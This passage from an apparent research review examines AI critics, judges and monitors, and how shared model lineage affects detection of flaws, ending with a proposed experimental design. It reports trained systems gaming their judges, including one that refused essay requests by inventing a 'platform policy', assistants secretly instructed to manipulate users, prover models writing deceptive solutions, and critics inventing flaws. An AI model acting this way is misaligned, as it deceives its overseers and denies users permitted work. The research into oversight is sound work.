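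The trained systems did mislead the people who judged them, and the rerun doesn't change that measurement. But it is now much less certain how often ordinary feedback training produces such systems. The programming result is more useful here because its reward reasonably imitated hurried students who run a couple of simple tests. A critic could have helped both groups, for instance by checking a quote against the story or suggesting a harder test. But if the critic lacks the same information as the system, raters can again judge only how convincing the answer sounds.

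### Systems trained against AI judges

In the closest recent experiments, researchers trained systems against AI judges, with no human raters. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated the verdicts of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth. They trained smaller judges to predict its 0-to-9 scores, then trained three systems to earn high scores from those judges.

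Some of the judges gave a score without writing out their reasoning first. Systems trained against them eventually earned almost the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from the large model fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Other judges learned to reason in writing before giving a score, by imitating the large model's reasoning. Systems trained against these judges also earned high scores from the large model, which looked like success.

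Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that one of these systems had learned a trick. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, claiming that "platform policy" forbade such writing. It then added a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, praised its refusal, and invented a policy that banned exactly this request. They inspected more than 100 answers, and the system used the same strategy in all of them. The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the system's creative writing to a standard model's about 90% of the time. Warning the large model of the trick in its instructions didn't help.

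Testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed the difference between them. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the large model, a judge that scored immediately reached 88, and the judge behind the refusal trick reached 86. A critic's results on a fixed set of answers may be just as poor a guide to what a system will learn from it.

The way a judge is trained may also affect whether tricks that exploit it fool the large model too. In the experiment, systems exploited judges that had learned to reason without imitating the large model's reasoning, but did not fool the large model itself. For the smaller of the two judges tested, agreement with the large model was almost the same either way (85.1 and 85.9). One explanation is that imitation passed on the large model's weaknesses along with its judgement, so a trick that worked on the judge also worked on the large model. Another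 is that the imitating judges were harder to fool, which forced the systems to find a stronger trick.

A human rater would notice at once that there was no essay, so human verdicts should stop tricks this crude. The tricks that remain would be those that fool both the critic and the rater.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested whether training a system against a checker model also changes how well people can detect errors. The system was told to solve school mathematics problems with known answers either correctly or incorrectly, and in both cases to get the checker to accept its solution. The researchers alternated between training the checker and training the system, then gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over successive rounds, the contractors became more accurate on the honest solutions and less accurate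 on the deceptive ones, although the figures for deceptive solutions come from a pilot study with design flaws.

The checker did improve in this experiment. In every round, Kirchner and colleagues retrained it from the same starting point on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones, and the system needed more and more training to find a wrong solution that the checker would accept. A developer could train critics in the same way, by collecting the errors that earlier critics missed and training each new critic on them from a fixed checkpoint. This requires knowing which solutions are wrong, which takes expert judgement for essays or conversations.

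A checker as large as the system did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a system can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker that resembles it, though poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result. Both models were always from the GPT-4 family, so only their relative size varied. If the suspicion is right, a critic that shares weights with the system it evaluates would be particularly easy to exploit.

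Training for easy checking also produced somewhat lower accuracy than training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses this by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that a checker can follow it. Only the rewriting model learns from the checker's approval.

### The critic's own incentive

The critic also learns from approval if raters' rankings of its critiques determine its reward. Suppose raters accept 95% of nitpicks, which are true and easy to check, and half of claims about an unfamiliar library, whether true or false. The critic then gets more reward, on average, for a nitpick than for a serious comment about the library. The critic and the system it evaluates may both learn to persuade the same raters.

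This argument rests on incentives, and neither of OpenAI's critic experiments tested it. Related problems appear when critics are rewarded for the right verdict and nobody checks their reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) points out that a model grading mathematical proofs can earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark while citing flaws that don't exist. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), critics trained only on their verdicts tend to write superficial, formulaic and nitpicking comments.

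Developers can counter the incentive by tying the reward to facts that a rater's opinion can't change. CriticGPT's planted bugs do this for one or a few flaws in each answer. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a model that checks proofs is rewarded when its analysis agrees with the errors that experts identified, so it gains little by inventing a flaw. *DeepSeekMath-V2* adds a second model that checks whether each reported flaw is real and justifies the mark. But that model can make mistakes, and the critic may learn to exploit them. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a model that graded critiques became steadily less accurate during the critic's training if the researchers left it fixed. Updating it throughout training prevented this.

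Training a critic may not require human critiques for every example, which would be expensive to collect. Li and colleagues varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000 while keeping 60,000 comparisons fixed. Their critic improved with more critiques, and even a few thousand helped.

Another option is to reward critics when their feedback helps a model correct its answer. With feedback from critics trained this way, the models in *RefCritic* (2025) solved about 7 percentage points more problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. Xi and colleagues checked whether such critics also give good reasons by having GPT-4o compare 600 critiques with reference solutions. All 600 had led to a wrong answer being corrected. GPT-4o found that 96.2% judged the answer correctly and 93.3% were of high quality. This is to be expected, because a plausible but false complaint rarely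 leads to a correction. However, the sample left out critiques of answers that were already right, where false alarms do their damage.

*AdvancedMathBench* also runs its checker eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs do. If each run independently catches a flaw 30% of the time, at least one of the eight will catch it 94% of the time. But if each run wrongly rejects 5% of sound proofs, the eight together reject 34%. And all eight runs may miss the same flaw if the model has a misconception.

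### Keeping the training check apart from the reviewer

OpenAI keeps the automatic checks that train Codex separate from the reviewer that comments on people's code. Trębacz and colleagues give practical reasons for this, such as the different tolerance for false alarms, and the filtering example shows another advantage. After two rounds, about 10% of answers still had flaws that the training critic rarely caught. If the developer used the same critic to review the finished system's work, it would report only one in ten of those flaws. A reviewer with different blind spots might report six in ten, and a rise in the number of bugs it found would warn the developer that training had gone wrong.

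This only works if the reviewer catches errors that the training check misses. The large model in Liu and colleagues' experiment played a similar role, since the systems never trained directly on its scores, but the refusal trick still fooled it. Training the Codex reviewer as a separate task gives it a different goal from the code generator, but it can still share the generator's misconceptions.

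Use by programmers could also create a new feedback loop. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz says that programmers' reactions to its comments, and the edits they make in response, could provide extra training signals, but warns that relying on such figures could favour what is easy to measure over what matters. A reviewer trained on positive reactions has the same incentive to persuade as a critic trained on raters' rankings. Bugs that turn up later would be a more reliable signal, because they don't depend on whether anyone believed the comment. But they can take months to appear, and bugs that nobody finds would provide no signal.

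## Unrelated critics, and experiments that would isolate lineage

A developer who wants a critic with different blind spots from the evaluated system can use another company's model, an older or smaller model, or a new critic trained from the same base model (the network after its initial training). Each of these critics still shares some history with the evaluated system, and some are also less skilled.

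| Critic | What it still shares with the system | Skill that may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | Public data, and sometimes text that one model wrote and the other trained on | Special training as a critic, if outsiders can't fine-tune the model |
| An older or smaller model from the same developer | The model family, with much of its data and training method | Finding subtle flaws and avoiding false alarms |
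| A new critic from the same base model | Everything learned in initial training | Little, once the developer has trained it to criticise |

Training a new critic from the base model removes only what later training added. If feedback training gave the evaluated system a tendency to write confidently, the new critic might not share it. But if the base model had wrongly learned that JavaScript counts months from 1, both would inherit the error. The new critic also has to learn to write useful critiques. The summary critic built by Saunders and colleagues wrote more helpful critiques than an InstructGPT model that came from the same base model.

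A smaller model usually writes less helpful critiques, but it may contain knowledge that a larger one lacks. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion weights for a range of language tasks, then used their answers to train models with 7 to 9 billion. The larger models gained most on tasks where the two had made different errors beforehand. The small model also got some questions right that the large one got wrong even after training on the correct answers. When the large model was trained on the small model's answers instead, it got 42% of these questions right. Some of those may be lucky guesses, but the large models apparently did learn something from the small ones.

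Another company's model can be as skilled as the evaluated system, but the company's name is a poor guide to how a model will judge. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models as right or wrong. Every judge was more generous to models whose errors resembled its own, including models from other developers, even after accounting for each model's accuracy. One judge, the largest Qwen 2.5 model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model got 41%.

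### Auditing two models for shared errors

A developer can measure how often two models fail together instead of relying on names. The audit by Kuai and colleagues, which linked shared failures to judges' approval of wrong answers, compares the number of joint failures with the number predicted from the questions' difficulty. It fits a curve to each model's results on 1,000 biology and psychology questions to estimate the model's chance of failing a question of a given difficulty. It then simulates the two models many times, drawing their failures independently from these chances. If the real excess of joint failures over the prediction is larger than in nearly all the simulations, the two models fail together more often than difficulty can explain.

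The 18 models in the study form 153 pairs, so a few would pass this test by chance. Kuai and colleagues therefore applied a standard correction for testing many pairs at once.

A second measure asks whether the two models choose the same wrong option. Some wrong options are so tempting that a match means little, so the audit estimates each option's appeal from the other models' mistakes. Let c be the probability that two independent wrong answers would match, which is the sum of the squared shares of the wrong options. Each question that both models get wrong then contributes

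−log(c) × (match − c)

where "match" is 1 if they chose the same option and 0 if not. With nine wrong options of equal appeal, c is 0.11 and a match adds 1.95. If one option attracts 80% of the wrong answers and the other eight share the rest, c is about 0.65 and a match adds only 0.16. The score for a pair is the total divided by the number of questions.

| Pair | Same family? | Score |
|---|---|---|
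| Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B | yes | 0.133 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | no | 0.053 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | yes | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | no | 0.050 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5 | no | 0.047 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 0.045 |

The two Llama models, successive versions of the same size, score far higher than the other pairs. Among the other pairs, those from different companies score about as high as those from one family. By this measure, a developer who replaced GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a critic for GPT-4o would have gained no independence. The comparison is rough because the score also rises with the number of questions that both models fail.

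The audit can't show why two models fail together. It works on one pair at a time, and its results go out of date when a developer updates a model. The link with judges' mistakes also depends on how much extra weight easy questions get. On a set of mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.44 with the main setting and between 0.03 and 0.28 with the five others that Kuai and colleagues tried.

Knowing which models fail together also helped little in their one application. They combined the votes of three AI judges, giving less weight to a judge whose failures coincided with those of the other judges or of the model it was judging. This raised accuracy on 500 new questions from 84.7% with equal votes to 88.2%, but weighting the judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1%. For now, the audit seems better suited to ruling out an obviously similar critic than to ranking the rest.

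### A third model that warns the user

None of those results involve a person reading an AI's advice. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested such advice in conversations where an AI assistant might be trying to manipulate the user. The 120 online participants each made four decisions: whom to hire, which folders to open to a coding assistant, which plan to present to a company's board, and which fund to invest in. They discussed each decision with an assistant for 9 to 11 turns. In two of the conversations, the assistant had secret instructions to steer them to a particular choice, usually a bad one, and in the other two it helped honestly.

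Some participants also had a warden, another model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings of two or three sentences. The warden couldn't see the assistant's private reasoning or block its messages.

Manipulative assistants got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden lowered their success rate by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file task and 38 in the board task. The 19-point drop in the hiring task could have been due to chance.

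The warden also gave false warnings. When the assistant was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often. In the hiring task, the warden flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it sometimes flagged sound advice to choose the fund with the highest expected return as manipulation. Some of the 8.6-point drop may not reflect real harm, since participants who refused access to a folder often offered to paste in the text the assistant needed.

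Whether such a warden improves decisions overall depends on how common manipulation is. If a share q of assistants are manipulative and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden helps when

35.0q > 8.6(1 − q)

which means when q is above about 20%. Most users probably meet manipulative assistants much less often than that, so the warden would have to raise fewer false alarms or the manipulation would have to be much more harmful than a missed opportunity.

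The assistant was Gemini 3 Flash and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model from the same family. A related adviser can therefore protect people, at least against this kind of manipulation. However, every participant with a warden had this one, so the experiment doesn't show whether an unrelated warden would have done better. The assistant's manipulation also came from its instructions, which the warden didn't have, whereas both models could have learned the same misconception in training.

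Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations with AI models in place of the participants. Across seven model families, persuaders succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden. This fell to 13.5% when the warden was the weakest model in the persuader's family, and to 10.8% when it was the same model as the persuader. Persuaders therefore succeeded only about 3 percentage points more often against a much weaker warden than against their own model.

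In another simulation, small wardens from all seven families watched the same three persuaders: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. Some wardens came from the same family as the persuader, but the paper compares only the wardens' overall results. Sorting the conversations by whether the warden and persuader shared a family could give a first estimate of how much that matters. The estimate would be a weak guide to human behaviour, though, because the simulated participants followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did.

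### The nearest studies with human raters

Four searches of arXiv, a repository of research papers, found no experiment that varied a critic's lineage and measured how well human raters then detected flaws. The topics were critics from the evaluated system's family, annotators who favour their assistant's outputs, bias in AI-assisted ratings of translations, and AI suggestions that raise the same AI's scores. The searches did not cover medical databases, news or the wider web, and a company may have run such an experiment without publishing it.

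The closest study found is on machine translation. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), professional translators marked errors in German translations of English texts and then scored each passage out of 100. Some started with unmarked text, and others with errors already marked by GPT-4, which they could delete, change or add to. With GPT-4's marks, translators reported 1.63 errors per passage instead of 0.45 and gave an average score of 76.7 instead of 81.8.

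The marks didn't stop translators from reading the rest. The researchers inserted unmarked nonsense into some translations. Assisted translators marked it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for unassisted translators. But a phrase like "squirrels are never" in a sentence about a meeting is much easier to notice than the errors that a good critic misses.

One of the translation systems was built on GPT-4. It came first in both GPT-4's ratings and those of the assisted translators. Zouhar and colleagues see this as a sign of bias towards systems that use the same model, and suggest marking errors with two different models. The ranking alone can't establish a bias, since the GPT-4 translations may have been the best. To test for bias, the researchers would need another group of translators to rate the same texts with error marks from an unrelated model.

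Studies of text labelling show a similar shift towards the assistant's own answers. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts agreed with a model's labels 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues showed one group suggestions from GPT-4 and another group suggestions from Llama 3.1 for the same 200 excerpts. Researchers can then score each model against both groups' labels. If each model scores higher with the group that saw its own suggestions, the assistance favours a particular model and not AI answers in general. But these annotators were interpreting conversations, not looking for flaws, and the suggestions were the answers being scored. A critic would have to influence raters less directly, through its comments on another model's answer.

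### Crossing two answer families with two critic families

A direct test would take flawed answers from two model families, A and B, and have a critic from each family comment on all of them. Researchers would assign raters at random to an answer and one of its two critiques, without saying which model wrote either. Let D(answer, critic) be the share of known flaws that the assisted raters detect. The results might look like this:

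| | Critic from A | Critic from B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from A | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Answers from B | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The kinship penalty is the average loss in detection when the critic comes from the same family as the answer:

penalty = ½ × {[D(A,B) − D(A,A)] + [D(B,A) − D(B,B)]}

Here it is (0.06 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.07, so raters detect 7 more flaws in every 100 when the critic comes from the other family.

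A smaller experiment would give a misleading figure. If researchers used only answers from A, they would find a difference of 0.06, which is too low because critic A is slightly better than critic B in general. If they used only critic A, they would find a difference of 0.10 (0.70 versus 0.60), which is too high because the flaws in B's answers are easier to find. The uncorrected measure of family bias that Awuni and colleagues rejected for AI judges had the same fault, and its correlation with answer quality was 0.95.

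Using all four combinations cancels out general differences in skill and difficulty. If critic B were much worse, so that raters using it detected 10 fewer flaws in every 100, D(A,B) would be 0.56 and D(B,B) 0.52. The related critic would look better by 0.04 for answers from A and worse by 0.18 for answers from B, but the average penalty would still be 0.07.

This cancellation assumes that a critic's skill adds the same amount for both families. That assumption can fail if critic B is so weak that raters ignore it, so the two critics should be roughly equal in ability. They should also write a similar number of comments, or the experiment may measure thoroughness instead of shared lineage.

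If every verdict is independent, the standard error of the penalty with n verdicts in each of the four cells is

½ × √(sum of D(1 − D) over the four cells / n) = ½ × √(0.91/n)

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of 0.07 at the usual 5% significance level only if the standard error is no more than 0.025 (0.07/2.8). That takes about 370 verdicts per cell, or nearly 1,500 in total. Detecting a penalty half as large would take four times as many.

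Real verdicts are not independent, which raises these numbers. If each rater gives 20 verdicts in a cell, and two verdicts by the same rater have a correlation of only 0.05, the required number nearly doubles, to about 720 verdicts per cell.

Showing the same critique to several raters is even less efficient, because their verdicts all depend on whether it mentions the flaw. Suppose critiques mention 60% of flaws, and raters report 90% of the flaws that are mentioned and 10% of the others. The verdicts of two raters who see the same critique then have a correlation of about 0.63. With five raters per critique, the experiment needs about 1,300 verdicts on 260 flaws in each cell, compared with 370 verdicts on 370 flaws with one rater per critique. Collecting more flaws is therefore more efficient than collecting more verdicts on each one, unless flaws take a lot of work to confirm.

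Even a large experiment of this kind would cover only two families. The two might be unusually similar, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in the audit, so the penalty would be small even if lineage usually matters. Adding a third family would give three pairs to compare. Researchers could also include critics that share less and less with the evaluated system, such as the same model with another prompt, a critic retrained from its base, and an older model from its family. This would show whether detection improves as shared lineage decreases.

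### Natural flaws, sound answers and raters without a critic

This experiment has to use flaws that the models made themselves. A related critic usually has the knowledge to find an error that a person planted in correct work, so with planted flaws the measured penalty may be near zero even if the two models share many misconceptions. Planted flaws could still be a useful addition, because if the penalty appeared for natural flaws but not for planted ones, shared ignorance would be a more likely cause than a preference for the family's style.

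Tests or experts must confirm each naturally occurring flaw without help from either critic. For programs, researchers could run hidden tests on every answer and have experts find the faulty line in those that fail. A set of bugs that an AI reviewer had reported, like the set in OpenAI's recall test for Codex, would leave out the bugs the reviewer missed, which matter most here.

Natural flaws can be hard to collect from good models. In the code-review experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 failed 33 of 116 programming problems and Claude Opus 4.7 failed 10. At those rates, collecting 370 failures would take about 1,300 problems for GPT-5.5 and 4,300 for Claude. Harder problems would produce more failures per attempt, but the flaws might be too difficult for any critic or rater to find.

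A group of raters without a critic would show how much the penalty matters. In the example, raters detect an average of 61% of flaws with a related critic and 68% with an unrelated one. If raters working alone detect 45%, the related critic adds 16 points, nearly a third less than the 23 points an unrelated critic would add. If raters detect 63% alone, the related critic lowers their detection rate by 2 points.

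The experiment also needs sound answers, because even a critic that objects to everything would help raters detect more flaws. Let F(answer, critic) be the share of sound answers that raters wrongly mark down. Replacing D with F in the formula gives the increase in this share when the critic is unrelated. Suppose the increase is 0.05, perhaps because the critic mistakes the other family's unfamiliar methods for errors. If 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, raters who switch to an unrelated critic would catch 7 more flawed answers but wrongly mark down 45 more sound ones. A related critic could then be the better choice despite its blind spots.

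F combines how often a critic raises false alarms with how often raters believe them. Researchers could separate the two by instructing both critics to write a false but plausible critique of every sound answer and measuring how many raters accept it. A critic that rarely invents flaws may still be very convincing when it does, in which case raters would need more protection from its few mistakes than its precision suggests.
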